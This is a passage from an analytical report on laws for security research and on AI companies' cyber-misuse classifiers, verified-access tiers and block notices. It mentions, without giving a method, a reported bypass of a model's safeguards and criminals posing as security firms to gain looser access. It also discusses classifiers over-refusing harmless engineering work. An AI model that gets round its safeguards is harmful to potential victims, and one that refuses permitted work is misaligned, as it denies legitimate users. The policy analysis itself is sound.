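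Researchers would also have to carry out the tests themselves. The sources complained that officials had not considered AI agents, which security companies increasingly use to look for flaws without step-by-step supervision. If an accredited engineer started an agent that scanned a network overnight, it would be unclear whether the engineer had done the test personally.

The government worried that a broad defence would give malicious hackers legal cover, and some members of Parliament shared the concern. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a warning in the House of Lords in March against a "perverse incentive" that would let people with malevolent intent go free. Industry groups answer that Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States have less restrictive rules and have not reported any resulting difficulty in prosecuting criminals. That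 is encouraging, but these groups want the change, and the continuing campaign in Germany suggests that researchers there don't consider the matter settled.

CyberUp has proposed a wider defence that would depend on the facts of each case. In evidence published by the UK Parliament in January 2026, it suggested that courts should consider whether the benefits outweighed the harm, whether the work was proportionate, what the person intended and whether they were competent to do it. This would be fairer to people without certificates than the reported plan, but harder to predict, because a researcher would learn only at trial whether a judge or jury accepted the defence.

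Britain had not adopted the defence by the summer of 2026, when CyberUp still expected it in a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*. A similarly named bill became law on 8 July, according to the government factsheets for the *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026), but it deals with threats from foreign states and appears to be separate from this reform.

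The conditions in the four countries compare as follows:

| | United States (charging policy) | Belgium | Portugal | Britain (as reported in May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Solely good-faith work on a flaw | No intent to defraud or harm | Solely to find flaws and improve security | Security research |
| Limits on conduct | Designed to avoid harm | Only what is needed to demonstrate the flaw | Only what is necessary; some methods banned | Scanning only; stop once a flaw is found |
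| Reporting | Not required, but results must mainly serve security | To the owner and the government agency | Proper disclosure required | Terms not published |
| Money | No extortion | No payment unless agreed beforehand | Nothing beyond normal pay | Terms not published |
| Who qualifies | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Accredited British nationals |
| Effect | Federal prosecutors should not bring charges | No criminal liability | No criminal liability | A defence in court |

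Belgium offers the most to a stranger who finds a flaw by chance, because its law protects them without requiring a certificate. In return, it limits their freedom to decide when to publish. American researchers keep that freedom but have only the prosecutors' policy to rely on.

### Evidence that legal risk deters research

Governments that changed their rules generally assumed that fear of legal action was deterring people who could help find flaws. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium states that the fear of being sued "often prevents well-intentioned people" from looking for flaws and reporting them, but it gives no figures. Existing figures come mostly from surveys.

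According to a timeline in Computer Weekly, CyberUp found in November 2020 that 80% of security professionals were concerned they might be prosecuted just for doing their jobs. CyberUp campaigns to change the law, so it had an interest in that result, and people who were worried about the law were probably more likely to respond. Concern is also a low bar, since a penetration tester could report it and still keep working as usual.

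In an American survey reported in 2016 by a working group convened by the NTIA, 60% of the researchers who responded gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. But 92% said they generally coordinated with companies in some way before making a flaw public, so fear of the law evidently hadn't stopped most of them. It may still have kept some flaws from reaching the people who could repair them, and the survey couldn't include anyone who had already given up such work out of fear.

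The Record reported industry bodies' claims that British firms already route sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. Large firms can afford to do this, but researchers who work alone usually can't. The firms were not named, and nobody seems to have counted them, so the claims support the idea that legal risk moves research abroad but don't show how much.

The same article describes what happens when researchers depend on goodwill. One researcher had entered a criminal's network during an investigation and later raised this with a senior police officer, who said not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The officer may well have been right, but other researchers objected that a company can't get insurance or instruct its staff on the basis of such a remark.

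This is fairly good evidence that many researchers worry about the law and that the worry affects how they report flaws. It is weaker on how much research that worry prevents, and it doesn't show how many flaws stayed unrepaired because somebody feared a lawsuit. A country that introduces a safe harbour could learn more by comparing the number of reports before and after, though a new reporting office would attract reports even without a change in the law.

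### What a classifier can see of the legal conditions

A court judges conduct after it has happened. It can read the researcher's emails, check when the report reached the clinic and hear both sides before it punishes anyone. A misuse classifier judges text beforehand, in moments, and often before the user has done anything at all. That makes a large difference to which of the legal conditions it can check:

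| Legal condition | When the facts exist | What the classifier can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership or permission | Before the request | Only the user's claim, or documents that could be forged |
| A purpose of improving security | Before the request | Only what the user says about it |
| No more than the work requires | During the work | Much of it, because the requested actions are in the conversation |
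| Care to avoid harm | During the work | Some of it, such as a request to use a test copy, but not what else is connected to the system |
| A prompt report to the owner | After the work | At most a draft, with no proof that anyone sent it |
| Proper use and deletion of the results | After the work | Almost nothing |
| No extortion | Usually after the work | Only an open request for help with a threat |

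Three of these conditions concern events that usually come after the request, so even an honest researcher with complete paperwork can't prove in advance that they will report a flaw. More accurate classifiers won't solve this, because the evidence doesn't exist when the researcher makes the request.

Courts also need much more certainty to convict someone than classifiers need to block a request. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the formula for the blocking threshold gives 10 / (10 + 1), so a court should convict only if the chance of guilt is above about 91%. A company that considers a missed attack 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal should block a request if the chance that it is malicious is above 1%. A person whom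 any jury would acquit can therefore expect a refusal. Both decisions can be reasonable because a refusal does far less harm than a prison sentence.

Of the legal conditions, a classifier can best observe whether someone is going further than necessary. A request to show that a website exposes its records looks different from a request to copy all of them. Belgium's limit is therefore easier to turn into a classifier rule than the American definition, which depends mainly on purpose. The Belgian limit also fits Linder and colleagues' advice to judge a request by its technical content.

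Even so, an AI company couldn't simply adopt the Belgian limit. Code that proves a flaw on one clinic's website may also work on another's, and the classifier has no information about which site the user plans to use it on. Anthropic's rules are closer to the reported British plan. Users of Fable 5.1 may search source code for flaws, but the classifiers are still meant to block exploit development, which is often how a researcher proves a flaw is real.

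Anthropic has a reason to stop earlier that the British government doesn't have. A model can give users the skill to demonstrate a flaw, which is the danger Schneier described, whereas Belgium's law only removes a penalty for researchers who already have that skill. An AI company can therefore reasonably be stricter than a legislature, at least with users it knows nothing about.

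## What happens when a rule is written about tools instead of conduct?

Most hacking laws punish what a person does to someone else's computer, but some also restrict the programs a person could use to do it. Writing such a rule poses much the same problem as building a misuse classifier, because both require judging code before anyone has used it to cause harm.

### The "primarily" test in the Budapest Convention

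The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in November 2001. The reference article *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* reports that 81 states had ratified it by 2025. Article 6 requires countries to outlaw making, selling, distributing or obtaining a program "designed or adapted primarily" to break into computers, intercept data, or damage data or systems. Countries may opt out of the rule on programs, but not a matching rule on selling passwords.

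The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) describes how the drafters chose this wording. They hoped to cut off the supply of hacking tools before anyone used them, as a 1929 treaty had tried to do for counterfeit money. They thought prosecutors could rarely prove a case if the law covered only tools made exclusively for crime, but that covering every tool would make guilt depend entirely on the defendant's intent. They chose "primarily" as a compromise, expecting it to exclude most dual-use tools.

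Even when a tool was made mainly for crime, a conviction requires that the defendant directly intend somebody to use it for one of the listed crimes. A separate paragraph exempts work with other purposes, such as authorised testing or protecting a system. The explanatory report mentions "cracking-devices" that manufacturers build to test their own products.

The exemption suits a penetration tester with a contract, but it is less useful to the patient who investigates a clinic's website without permission, because that investigation may itself be illegal access. The patient would first need a law that exempts good-faith research, as Belgium's does.

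### Germany's law on hacking programs

Germany based section 202c of its criminal code on Article 6 but left out the word "primarily". From August 2007, anyone who prepared for computer espionage by making, obtaining or passing on a program "whose purpose" was to commit it could go to prison for up to a year.

The government's explanations left the offence's scope unclear. It first wrote that the offence covered a program if crime was one of its objective purposes, which could describe many security tools. When the upper house of parliament warned that the offence was very broad, the government replied that dual-use tools fell outside it. A parliamentary committee then recommended passing the text unchanged and noted that courts should read it in line with Article 6.

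Three people took the law to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court's decision of 18 May 2009, sets out their situations:

| Who complained | What they did | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| The head of a penetration-testing firm | Used dual-use tools, and also malware from anonymous hacker forums | The dual-use tools fell outside the law. The malware might fall within it, but obtaining it for tests that clients had ordered was not preparing a crime |
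| A computer science professor in Berlin | Gave students security scanners, knowing that a few misused them | The scanners were only suitable for crime, which was not enough |
| A Linux user | Installed the network scanner nmap | The same |

The court declined to hear the complaints because the law did not threaten the work they described. The three complainants lost, but the court's reasoning gave them most of the protection they wanted.

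The court held that a program's purpose is different from its suitability. A program falls under section 202c only if somebody wrote or modified it with the intention of committing such crimes, and only if that intention shows outwardly. It could show in the program's design or in advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. The court compared this with Germany's counterfeiting law, which legal commentators don't apply to a good colour copier just because it could also copy banknotes.

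The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, had told the court that the idea was unsound because a program's purpose always comes from the situation in which somebody uses it. Germany's computer scientists' association agreed that no one could define a program's purpose technically. The court avoided much of this difficulty by looking to the developer instead of the user. That works well for a published tool with a known author and a website, but less well for anonymous code.

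People who share malware for good reasons remained at risk. The court noted that most German legal scholars consider it enough for the offence that a person expects and accepts the misuse, whereas the Convention requires direct intent. A researcher who posts real malware on an open website for others to study could therefore commit a crime without wanting anyone to misuse it. The court suggested that penetration testers could reduce their risk by documenting their procedures and their clients' permission.

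Security professionals had waited 21 months for this answer. About three weeks later, The Register (2009) argued that the law had created legal uncertainty without reducing the spread of hacking tools in Germany or elsewhere. The court case supports the claim about uncertainty, since a professor had gone to court over ordinary teaching. The claim about the spread of tools is harder to judge, because nobody can easily count the tools a law prevented.

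### Britain's "likely" test and the prosecutors' questions

Britain chose something close to the option the Budapest drafters had rejected. Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which took effect in England and Wales in October 2008, applies to any program or data, whatever it was designed for. It is an offence to make or supply a program intending someone to use it for hacking, or to supply one "believing that it is likely" that someone will. The maximum sentence is two years.

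The word "likely" alarmed security professionals before the law came into force. A news report reposted by the Computer Crime Research Center described fears that the law could apply to penetration testers. The fears were reasonable, because criminals are likely to use almost any good security tool at some point.

The Act doesn't define "likely", but the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, tells prosecutors to consider what the program does and how much thought the suspect gave to who would use it. Sending a program to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals" looks better for the suspect than posting it openly. The suspect must have believed, not merely suspected, that misuse was likely.

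Prosecutors should also work through five questions. The table applies them to two invented tools, neither of which anybody built for crime:

| Prosecutors' question, in short | A popular commercial security scanner | A firmware-analysis tool released last week |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer make it solely to commit a computer crime? | No | No |
| Is it on wide commercial sale through legitimate channels? | Yes | No |
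| Do many people use it for legitimate purposes? | Yes | Not yet |
| Have many people installed it? | Yes | No |
| How does the criminal use compare with the intended one? | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |

Three of the five answers count against the new tool only because it is new. Antivirus reputation systems have the same bias. A researcher can't fix this by publicising the tool, because prosecutors may also ask why it was posted openly.

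The questions are still far better than a test of a tool's function alone, and a prosecutor can give each the weight it deserves. Lewys Martin, who pleaded guilty under section 3A, had also attacked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and the Kent police, so his case did not depend on what a tool was for. But guidance can change, and it doesn't bind a court. When prosecutors updated theirs in 2020, the CyberUp Campaign, which wants a legal defence for research, objected that it still gave no certainty (*Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’*, 2020).

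### The same wording in the UN convention

Article 11 of the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime repeats the Budapest formula almost word for word, including "primarily" and the exception for authorised testing. The negotiators apparently found no better wording in the two decades between the treaties. Seventy-two countries signed the new convention in October 2025 (TechCentral.ie, *UN member states sign cybercrime agreement despite industry, activist opposition*, 2025), but by March 2026 only Qatar had ratified it.

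Critics worry more about a neighbouring article, which outlaws seriously hindering a computer system "without right". According to CyberScoop, countries that copy this into national law without explicit protections could discourage legitimate tests that simulate attacks. The exception for authorised testing appears only in the article on tools. The Budapest Convention's explanatory report treats a test that the owner authorised as done "with right", even if it causes serious disruption. Countries could read the UN text in the same way, but a tester would have to check whether each one does.

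### Export controls on "intrusion software"

Export controls restrict tools more directly than criminal law does, because a company may need a licence before it sells anything. The countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement (41 in 2015) agree on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods to control. In December 2013, they added products connected with "intrusion software" to the list.

The definition covered software that was specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution so that the program ran outside instructions. The definition expressly excluded debuggers, hypervisors and reverse-engineering tools. Low-level engineers needed those exclusions because a debugger may switch off a protective measure and change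 what a program does next.

The controls covered products for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. They also covered the "technology" for developing it, which includes technical know-how. Most of the trouble came from the control on technology.

#### The American draft of 2015

Each country writes its own rules to carry out the agreement. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. The bureau said the controls would cover penetration-testing products and proprietary research on flaws and how to exploit them. It planned to refuse licences by default for anything with rootkit or zero-day capabilities.

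Under that draft, an American who found a flaw in a German company's router might have needed a licence to send the company the technical details, but would not have needed one to publish them, because American export rules exempt published technology. The draft could have made it easier to publish an unrepaired flaw than to report it to the company able to repair it. British prosecutors and the German court, by contrast, treat openness as a reason for suspicion.

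The bureau received almost 300 comments. Many objected that the controls were too broad, described the intended products inaccurately, and required licences for work that improved security, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the rule would directly affect his research and that the bureau's published clarifications had not resolved the vagueness.

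#### What the new wording fixed

The US government dropped the draft and went back to the other countries to renegotiate. In December 2017, they published three main changes, which the bureau later explained in the Federal Register (2021):

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| The controls refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of any operation of it or communication with it | They aim more closely at products that direct software on a victim's machine |
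| They exclude technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident | Researchers can send a manufacturer the details of a flaw, and defenders can share what they learn from an attack |
| They exclude products that only provide basic software updates and upgrades | Ordinary updaters, which also deliver code to other people's machines, need no licence |

The exclusion for disclosure and incident response probably helped researchers most. It depends on why people share the information, so it applies even when the information would be as useful to an attacker. It also covers any recipient, which matters because a researcher can't choose which company made the faulty product. The bureau can still ask for evidence that an exchange qualifies.

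"Command and control" is narrower, but it still describes what software does. Penetration testers imitate attackers, so they also direct software on their clients' machines. The new phrase couldn't separate the two groups, and neither of the two exclusions covered the testers' products.

The United States dealt with that problem through a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which took effect in March 2022. It lets companies send these products to most countries without applying for a licence. It excludes some governments and private buyers, but makes allowances for certain trusted buyers and for vulnerability disclosure. Exporters may not use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without its owner's permission. The bureau later added a matching condition to its exception for encryption products, according to Mayer Brown's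 *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity* (2022).

The Bureau of Industry and Security received only twelve comments on this version, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2022). The drop from almost 300 suggests that the new wording had met most of the objections, though some researchers may have tired of the subject. The new wording also made the rules more complicated. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) that the exception depended so heavily on the facts of each export that it would be useful for only a narrow set of transactions. A large security company can pay someone to work through those facts, but a researcher selling a first tool from home may decide not to sell abroad.

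### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government took more than eight years to turn the 2013 definition into a working rule. In June 2026, it applied export controls to two AI models within three days of their release.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, after learning of a report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Officials were also concerned about Chinese access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

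As Anthropic described it, the order depended on the model and the user's nationality, not on what the user was doing. A Canadian engineer repairing a hospital's software lost access just as a foreign spy would. Every American lost access too, because of the problem with checking nationality.

Anthropic tested whether less capable models could match the results in the report. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in the report. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the order lifted, but it named the models, including some from other companies. If the result is right, the order withheld nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, and American export controls can do little to restrict a model from China.

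The government had a better case for a short pause than for a lasting ban. On 12 June, officials could not yet know whether the bypass was narrow or would give access to all of Mythos 5's capabilities. Weaker models could reproduce the results in the report, but that doesn't show what else the bypass might have revealed.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter urging the government to reverse the order. Its organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had seen a copy of the findings, said they involved defensive work and not mass exploitation. She argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

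Her prediction was right at first. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier that blocked more harmless coding requests. Stamos's fear has proved less accurate, because Anthropic has allowed every user of Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws since September.

On 26 June, before lifting the order completely, the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. As with Wassenaar, a broad rule about a tool soon gained an exception for particular users.

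Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since proposed a common way to score how serious a bypass is. It uses four criteria: how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much effort an attack would still require, how easily people could find the method, and how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools. By Anthropic's account, the June report would score low on the last criterion. A government could compare any tool with existing ones in the same way, without guessing at anyone's purpose, but it would need to repeat the comparison as freely available tools improve.

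### Who can check a tool's purpose?

None of these rules judges a tool by its function alone. The word "primarily", the German court's requirement of an outward sign of intent, and the exclusion for bug reports all depend on purpose, while the American licence exception also depends on who the user is. These tests require someone who can check such facts. An exporter can question a customer before shipping, but a misuse classifier has only the conversation to go on.

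AI companies could still borrow some of this wording. The Wassenaar countries excluded debuggers and hypervisors by name, and Anthropic could add such tools to its published list of benign work, along with drivers and boot code. This would take little effort and give a classifier's developers a clear reason to collect harmless examples of each. It would not help someone who invents a new kind of tool.

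The German test could also help when a program's purpose is clear from its design, for example when it has a remote-control feature hidden from the computer's owner. But the test depends on the developer's intention. When a model writes the code, the closest thing to a developer is the user, and the classifier has little information about the user.

A classifier might therefore tell from the code that the Berlin professor's scanner was an ordinary security tool. But it could not tell from the code that the penetration tester had obtained the malware lawfully, because that depended on the clients having agreed to the tests.

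## Can identity checks and appeals correct the errors?

A conversation can't prove that a user has permission to do the work, so AI companies have begun to collect evidence about users before the work starts. Under verified access, a user proves their identity and describes their work, and the company loosens its safeguards for that user.

An attacker can easily type "I have permission" into a prompt. A passport check is harder to fake, and it gives the company someone to hold responsible. It also lets the company base part of its judgement on what the user does with the access, which it can withdraw if the work goes beyond what the user described.

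### How verification changes the estimate

In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a model to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw. 950 want to check their own systems, and 50 want to attack someone else's. The company that runs the model considers answering a harmful request 99 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one, so it blocks any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. The requests all look the same and 5% are harmful, so the company blocks all 1,000.

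The company then introduces an identity check. Sixty percent of the honest users apply and pass, and two percent of the attackers get through with a false or borrowed identity.

| Group | Harmless | Harmful | Chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the check | 950 | 50 | 5% | Block |
| Verified users | 570 | 1 | 0.2% | Allow |
| Unknown users, after the check | 380 | 49 | 11.4% | Block |

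The same request now gets an answer if it comes from a verified user and a refusal if it comes from an unknown one. In terms of odds, the calculation for verified users is

odds of harm after the check = odds before × (share of attackers who pass ÷ share of honest users who pass)

which here is (50 ÷ 950) × (0.02 ÷ 0.60), or about 1 to 570. Only the ratio of the two pass rates matters. If the company added a tedious form that made half of the honest users and half of the attackers give up, verified users would be no safer as a group, and 285 honest people would have lost access for nothing.

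The check also makes the remaining users look riskier, because most of those who leave the unknown group are honest. If the company refused only users whose risk was above 10%, it would have answered everyone before introducing the check, but afterwards it would refuse the 380 honest people who hadn't passed.

Strict checks matter in this example because if six of the 50 attackers got through instead of one, the chance of harm among verified users would rise just above 1%, and the company would have to block verified users too. More dangerous requests need a stronger check, which is a good reason to have several levels of access. If a miss were 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the company would refuse even the verified users in the table.

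### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 and ran it with a single level of access until October. Anthropic now offers three:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
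| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| People covered | The applicant, or any number in an organisation | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None |

Approved users get looser safeguards on recent Opus and Sonnet models and on Mythos. In June, only a few trusted partners could use Mythos, but by October an independent researcher with a passport and a paid plan could apply to use Mythos 5.1, which still has safeguards that vary by tier.

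To get Defense Access, an individual needs an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. It must also confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login and will stop accepting long-lived keys.

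Red Team Access requires much more. The organisation must do background checks, control the devices its testers use and restrict their outgoing network traffic. A company's own testing team must document the company's security programme, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also supply professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

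Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems, though Anthropic includes independent bug bounty research in that category. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients.

Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data unless their organisation already has an exemption. Anthropic is developing an alternative that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. It entered public beta on 24 November, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. It might satisfy a company worried about its intellectual property, but it is an enterprise product, so it does little for someone like techtipsy.

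Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. Some of these have administrative causes. SC Media reported that users complained in April that Claude didn't recognise their approved exemptions through the API. On most business plans, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns it to particular people or projects. If a company on the API puts too many people in one of the two higher tiers, every project there loses the access until the company is back within the limit.

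The October tiers may also help with the complaint that Anthropic's rules forbid lawful work. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email that a recipient posted in September, ruled out everything in the prohibited category, including software for controlling compromised machines. The October list of activities banned in every tier is shorter. It includes extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, but not defence evasion. Red Team Access covers imitating attackers, so a company may now be able to get help testing its antivirus software against a disguised intruder, though Anthropic doesn't mention that case.

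### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced an identity-based pilot programme in February. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how the programme handled a request much like the one in the invented example, for a demonstration exploit of a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. A user with default access got a warning about cybersecurity risk or a partial answer without the exploit, while a verified user got working code. When the user then asked to try the exploit on a live website, the verified account received only defensive advice, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for more closely vetted customers, complied. The second request contained no evidence that the site's owner had agreed, so OpenAI was relying entirely on what it knew about the customer.

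Since August, OpenAI has called the programme Daybreak and divided it into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported how often its models completed a set of advanced requests, such as ones about bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

| Access | Model tested | Advanced requests completed | Who may apply, as of November |
|---|---|---|---|
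| Default | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | No application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | Individuals and organisations |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% | Organisations |

Blue removed the separate safeguards that screen requests, but the model itself still declined nearly all of these. OpenAI exceeded 2% only by training another model to refuse less. In *CyberDualEval*, by contrast, filters and fallbacks accounted for almost every refusal. Both results can be right, because if a filter has already blocked a request, we can't tell whether the model would have declined it too. An AI company that fixes its classifier may find that the model still refuses the same people.

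OpenAI chose the requests in this test because they were difficult, and Blue is meant for defensive work, so the 2.0% doesn't show how Blue handles malware analysis or code review. One request was for a Mac tool that bypasses password prompts and reads a browser's stored cookies, with no reason given. Most companies would want to refuse that request from a stranger.

Blue also doesn't loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. By November, according to OpenAI, Blue users could get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but getting fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals for Blue users on Astra too. Until then, an individual has to choose between the strongest model with standard safeguards and an older or weaker model with looser ones.

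### Four people who might apply

A penetration tester at a large bank fits both programmes well. The bank can provide an annual report with a cybersecurity section, which Anthropic accepts as evidence, and can afford to issue controlled devices. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase among the first participants. The same tester at a new start-up could have trouble. Anthropic also accepts a security certification or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year, but a young company may have neither, and Red Team Access isn't available on the Team plan that many small companies buy.

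An independent researcher who writes exploits is in a worse position. Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access. This covers confirming that a reported flaw is real, but exploit development requires Red Team Access. In practice the two tasks overlap, since a working exploit is often the proof that a flaw is real. OpenAI likewise offers individuals only Blue, apart from a few existing exceptions.

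Independent researchers might find it easier to get access if they register a company. Anthropic accepts a security firm for Red Team Access if the firm has recently received credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. But the credit has to be in the firm's name, and many independent researchers publish under their own. A small firm without such a credit needs at least two testers with certificates, so a researcher who works alone can't qualify that way. These rules would exclude some of the best exploit researchers because of how they are employed.

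Maintainers of open-source projects have an easier route, because Anthropic names them among the people Defense Access is for. Many won't need it, since Anthropic says its ordinary models can review code and repair known flaws, but some might need it to check whether a reported flaw can be exploited. Individual access covers only the applicant, so each volunteer on a project would have to apply separately, and a volunteer who contributes under a pseudonym would have to show Anthropic a passport.

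OpenAI asks the maintainer for more. Individuals must be at least 18, live in a region where Daybreak is available, have a paid plan, and use a physical security key, a small device that confirms who is logging in. OpenAI also has a separate scheme that gives selected maintainers of critical projects conditional access to its security tools.

The systems engineer is the hardest to fit into the programme. Someone writing boot code for a new circuit board doesn't think of it as security work and has no reason to apply until a classifier blocks it. Helton's block notice in April linked to Anthropic's form, so the engineer would probably find the programme then. But the application asks applicants to describe their security work, and getting a board to start isn't obviously security work.

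An employer could solve this for some engineers by giving them Defense Access, which Anthropic suggests for developers who do "security-adjacent work". An organisation can include as many people as it likes. OpenAI's categories suit these engineers less well. It lists reverse engineering under authorised offensive testing, so an engineer who has to study an old driver without its source code might need Red, even if the driver only runs a scanner.

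An identity check is also the wrong remedy for this engineer, because the boot code is harmless whoever writes it. A company that sends every wrongly blocked engineer to a verification programme could end up asking people for passports before they can do harmless work.

Approval would not help some systems engineers. Anthropic's programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so an engineer whose chip code triggers the separate limits on advanced AI development would still lose access to the stronger model.

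### Stolen accounts and false credentials

The more a verified account can do, the more it is worth to a thief. Anthropic's seven-day limit on API keys makes a leaked key useless within a week, and OpenAI's physical key requirement means a stolen password isn't enough to log in. These rules also protect honest users, whose accounts could be banned for what a thief does with them.

Identity checks also create new ways to lose access. OpenAI warns that a user who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently. Even with a recovery key, the user has to wait 48 hours. These conditions may be acceptable for a bank with an IT department, but they are a serious risk for someone who works alone.

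False credentials are a more direct threat. The espionage group GTG-1002 had already posed as a security company, and a criminal could set up a website for an invented firm in an afternoon. Anthropic therefore prefers evidence it can check with a registry or the body that issued a certificate, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Criminals use the models that Anthropic's programme covers. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. A criminal who got approval for Opus would presumably get more help from it than those attackers did. There appears to be no public case of someone abusing a verified account, but the programmes are less than a year old and a company might not disclose such a case.

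A user whose identity has been verified may still have a dishonest purpose. For example, a certified tester could have a grudge against a former employer. Anthropic asks organisations to confirm that someone authorises each test, but it doesn't learn whether the owner of a particular target agreed. To catch misuse by a real professional, it has to monitor what verified users do, which is the best argument for requiring data retention.

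Verification systems make their own mistakes. OpenAI admitted to a technical error in its checks for Daybreak Blue, removed access from the affected accounts, and told their owners that they could apply again but might not be approved. OpenAI didn't explain the error, but the removals suggest that the error may have let in people who had not properly passed. If so, the original approvals and the sudden loss of access were both failures of the check.

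Several OpenAI users have reported the opposite problem. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user wrote that they had passed the identity check but OpenAI still called them ineligible, while Anthropic had verified them instantly. In *Trusted Access cyber verification error*, people whom OpenAI had already verified said they failed when they tried again. These users can't see why they failed, and OpenAI may have had reasons it didn't share, so their accounts are better evidence of how little applicants are told than of how often the check is wrong.

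### What a block notice tells the user

People can appeal a block only if they know about it. Anthropic's apps show a notice when they switch to another model. For programs that use the API, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a response with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation. The example for "cyber" reads: "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm."

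An engineer can see from the category which classifier to complain about, but not which file, phrase or earlier message triggered it. This makes the trigger hard to find in a project with hundreds of files. Anthropic doesn't say why it gives so little detail, but a detailed explanation would also show attackers where the classifier's boundary lies.

For developers who use Anthropic's automatic fallback, a mistaken block can also affect later requests. Once a conversation has fallen back to a weaker model, the API can send further requests in it straight to that model for about an hour. This saves money when the classifier would block the conversation again, but it prolongs the effects of a mistaken block.

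Anthropic doesn't charge for "cyber" requests that a classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It does charge for requests blocked this early in three other categories: biology, advanced AI development, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It chose these because it had measured few false positives there as of September 2026. This strongly suggests that the cyber classifiers wrongly blocked too many requests for Anthropic to bill customers for them, though it published no rate.

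OpenAI's notices vary by product. The May message for users without special access suggested rephrasing the request if the warning seemed wrong, or joining the verification programme. Neither option reports a mistake to OpenAI. Programs that use its API may receive an error labelled "cyber_policy".

### How to get a decision reversed

The route depends on the decision and on who is objecting:

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
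|---|---|---|
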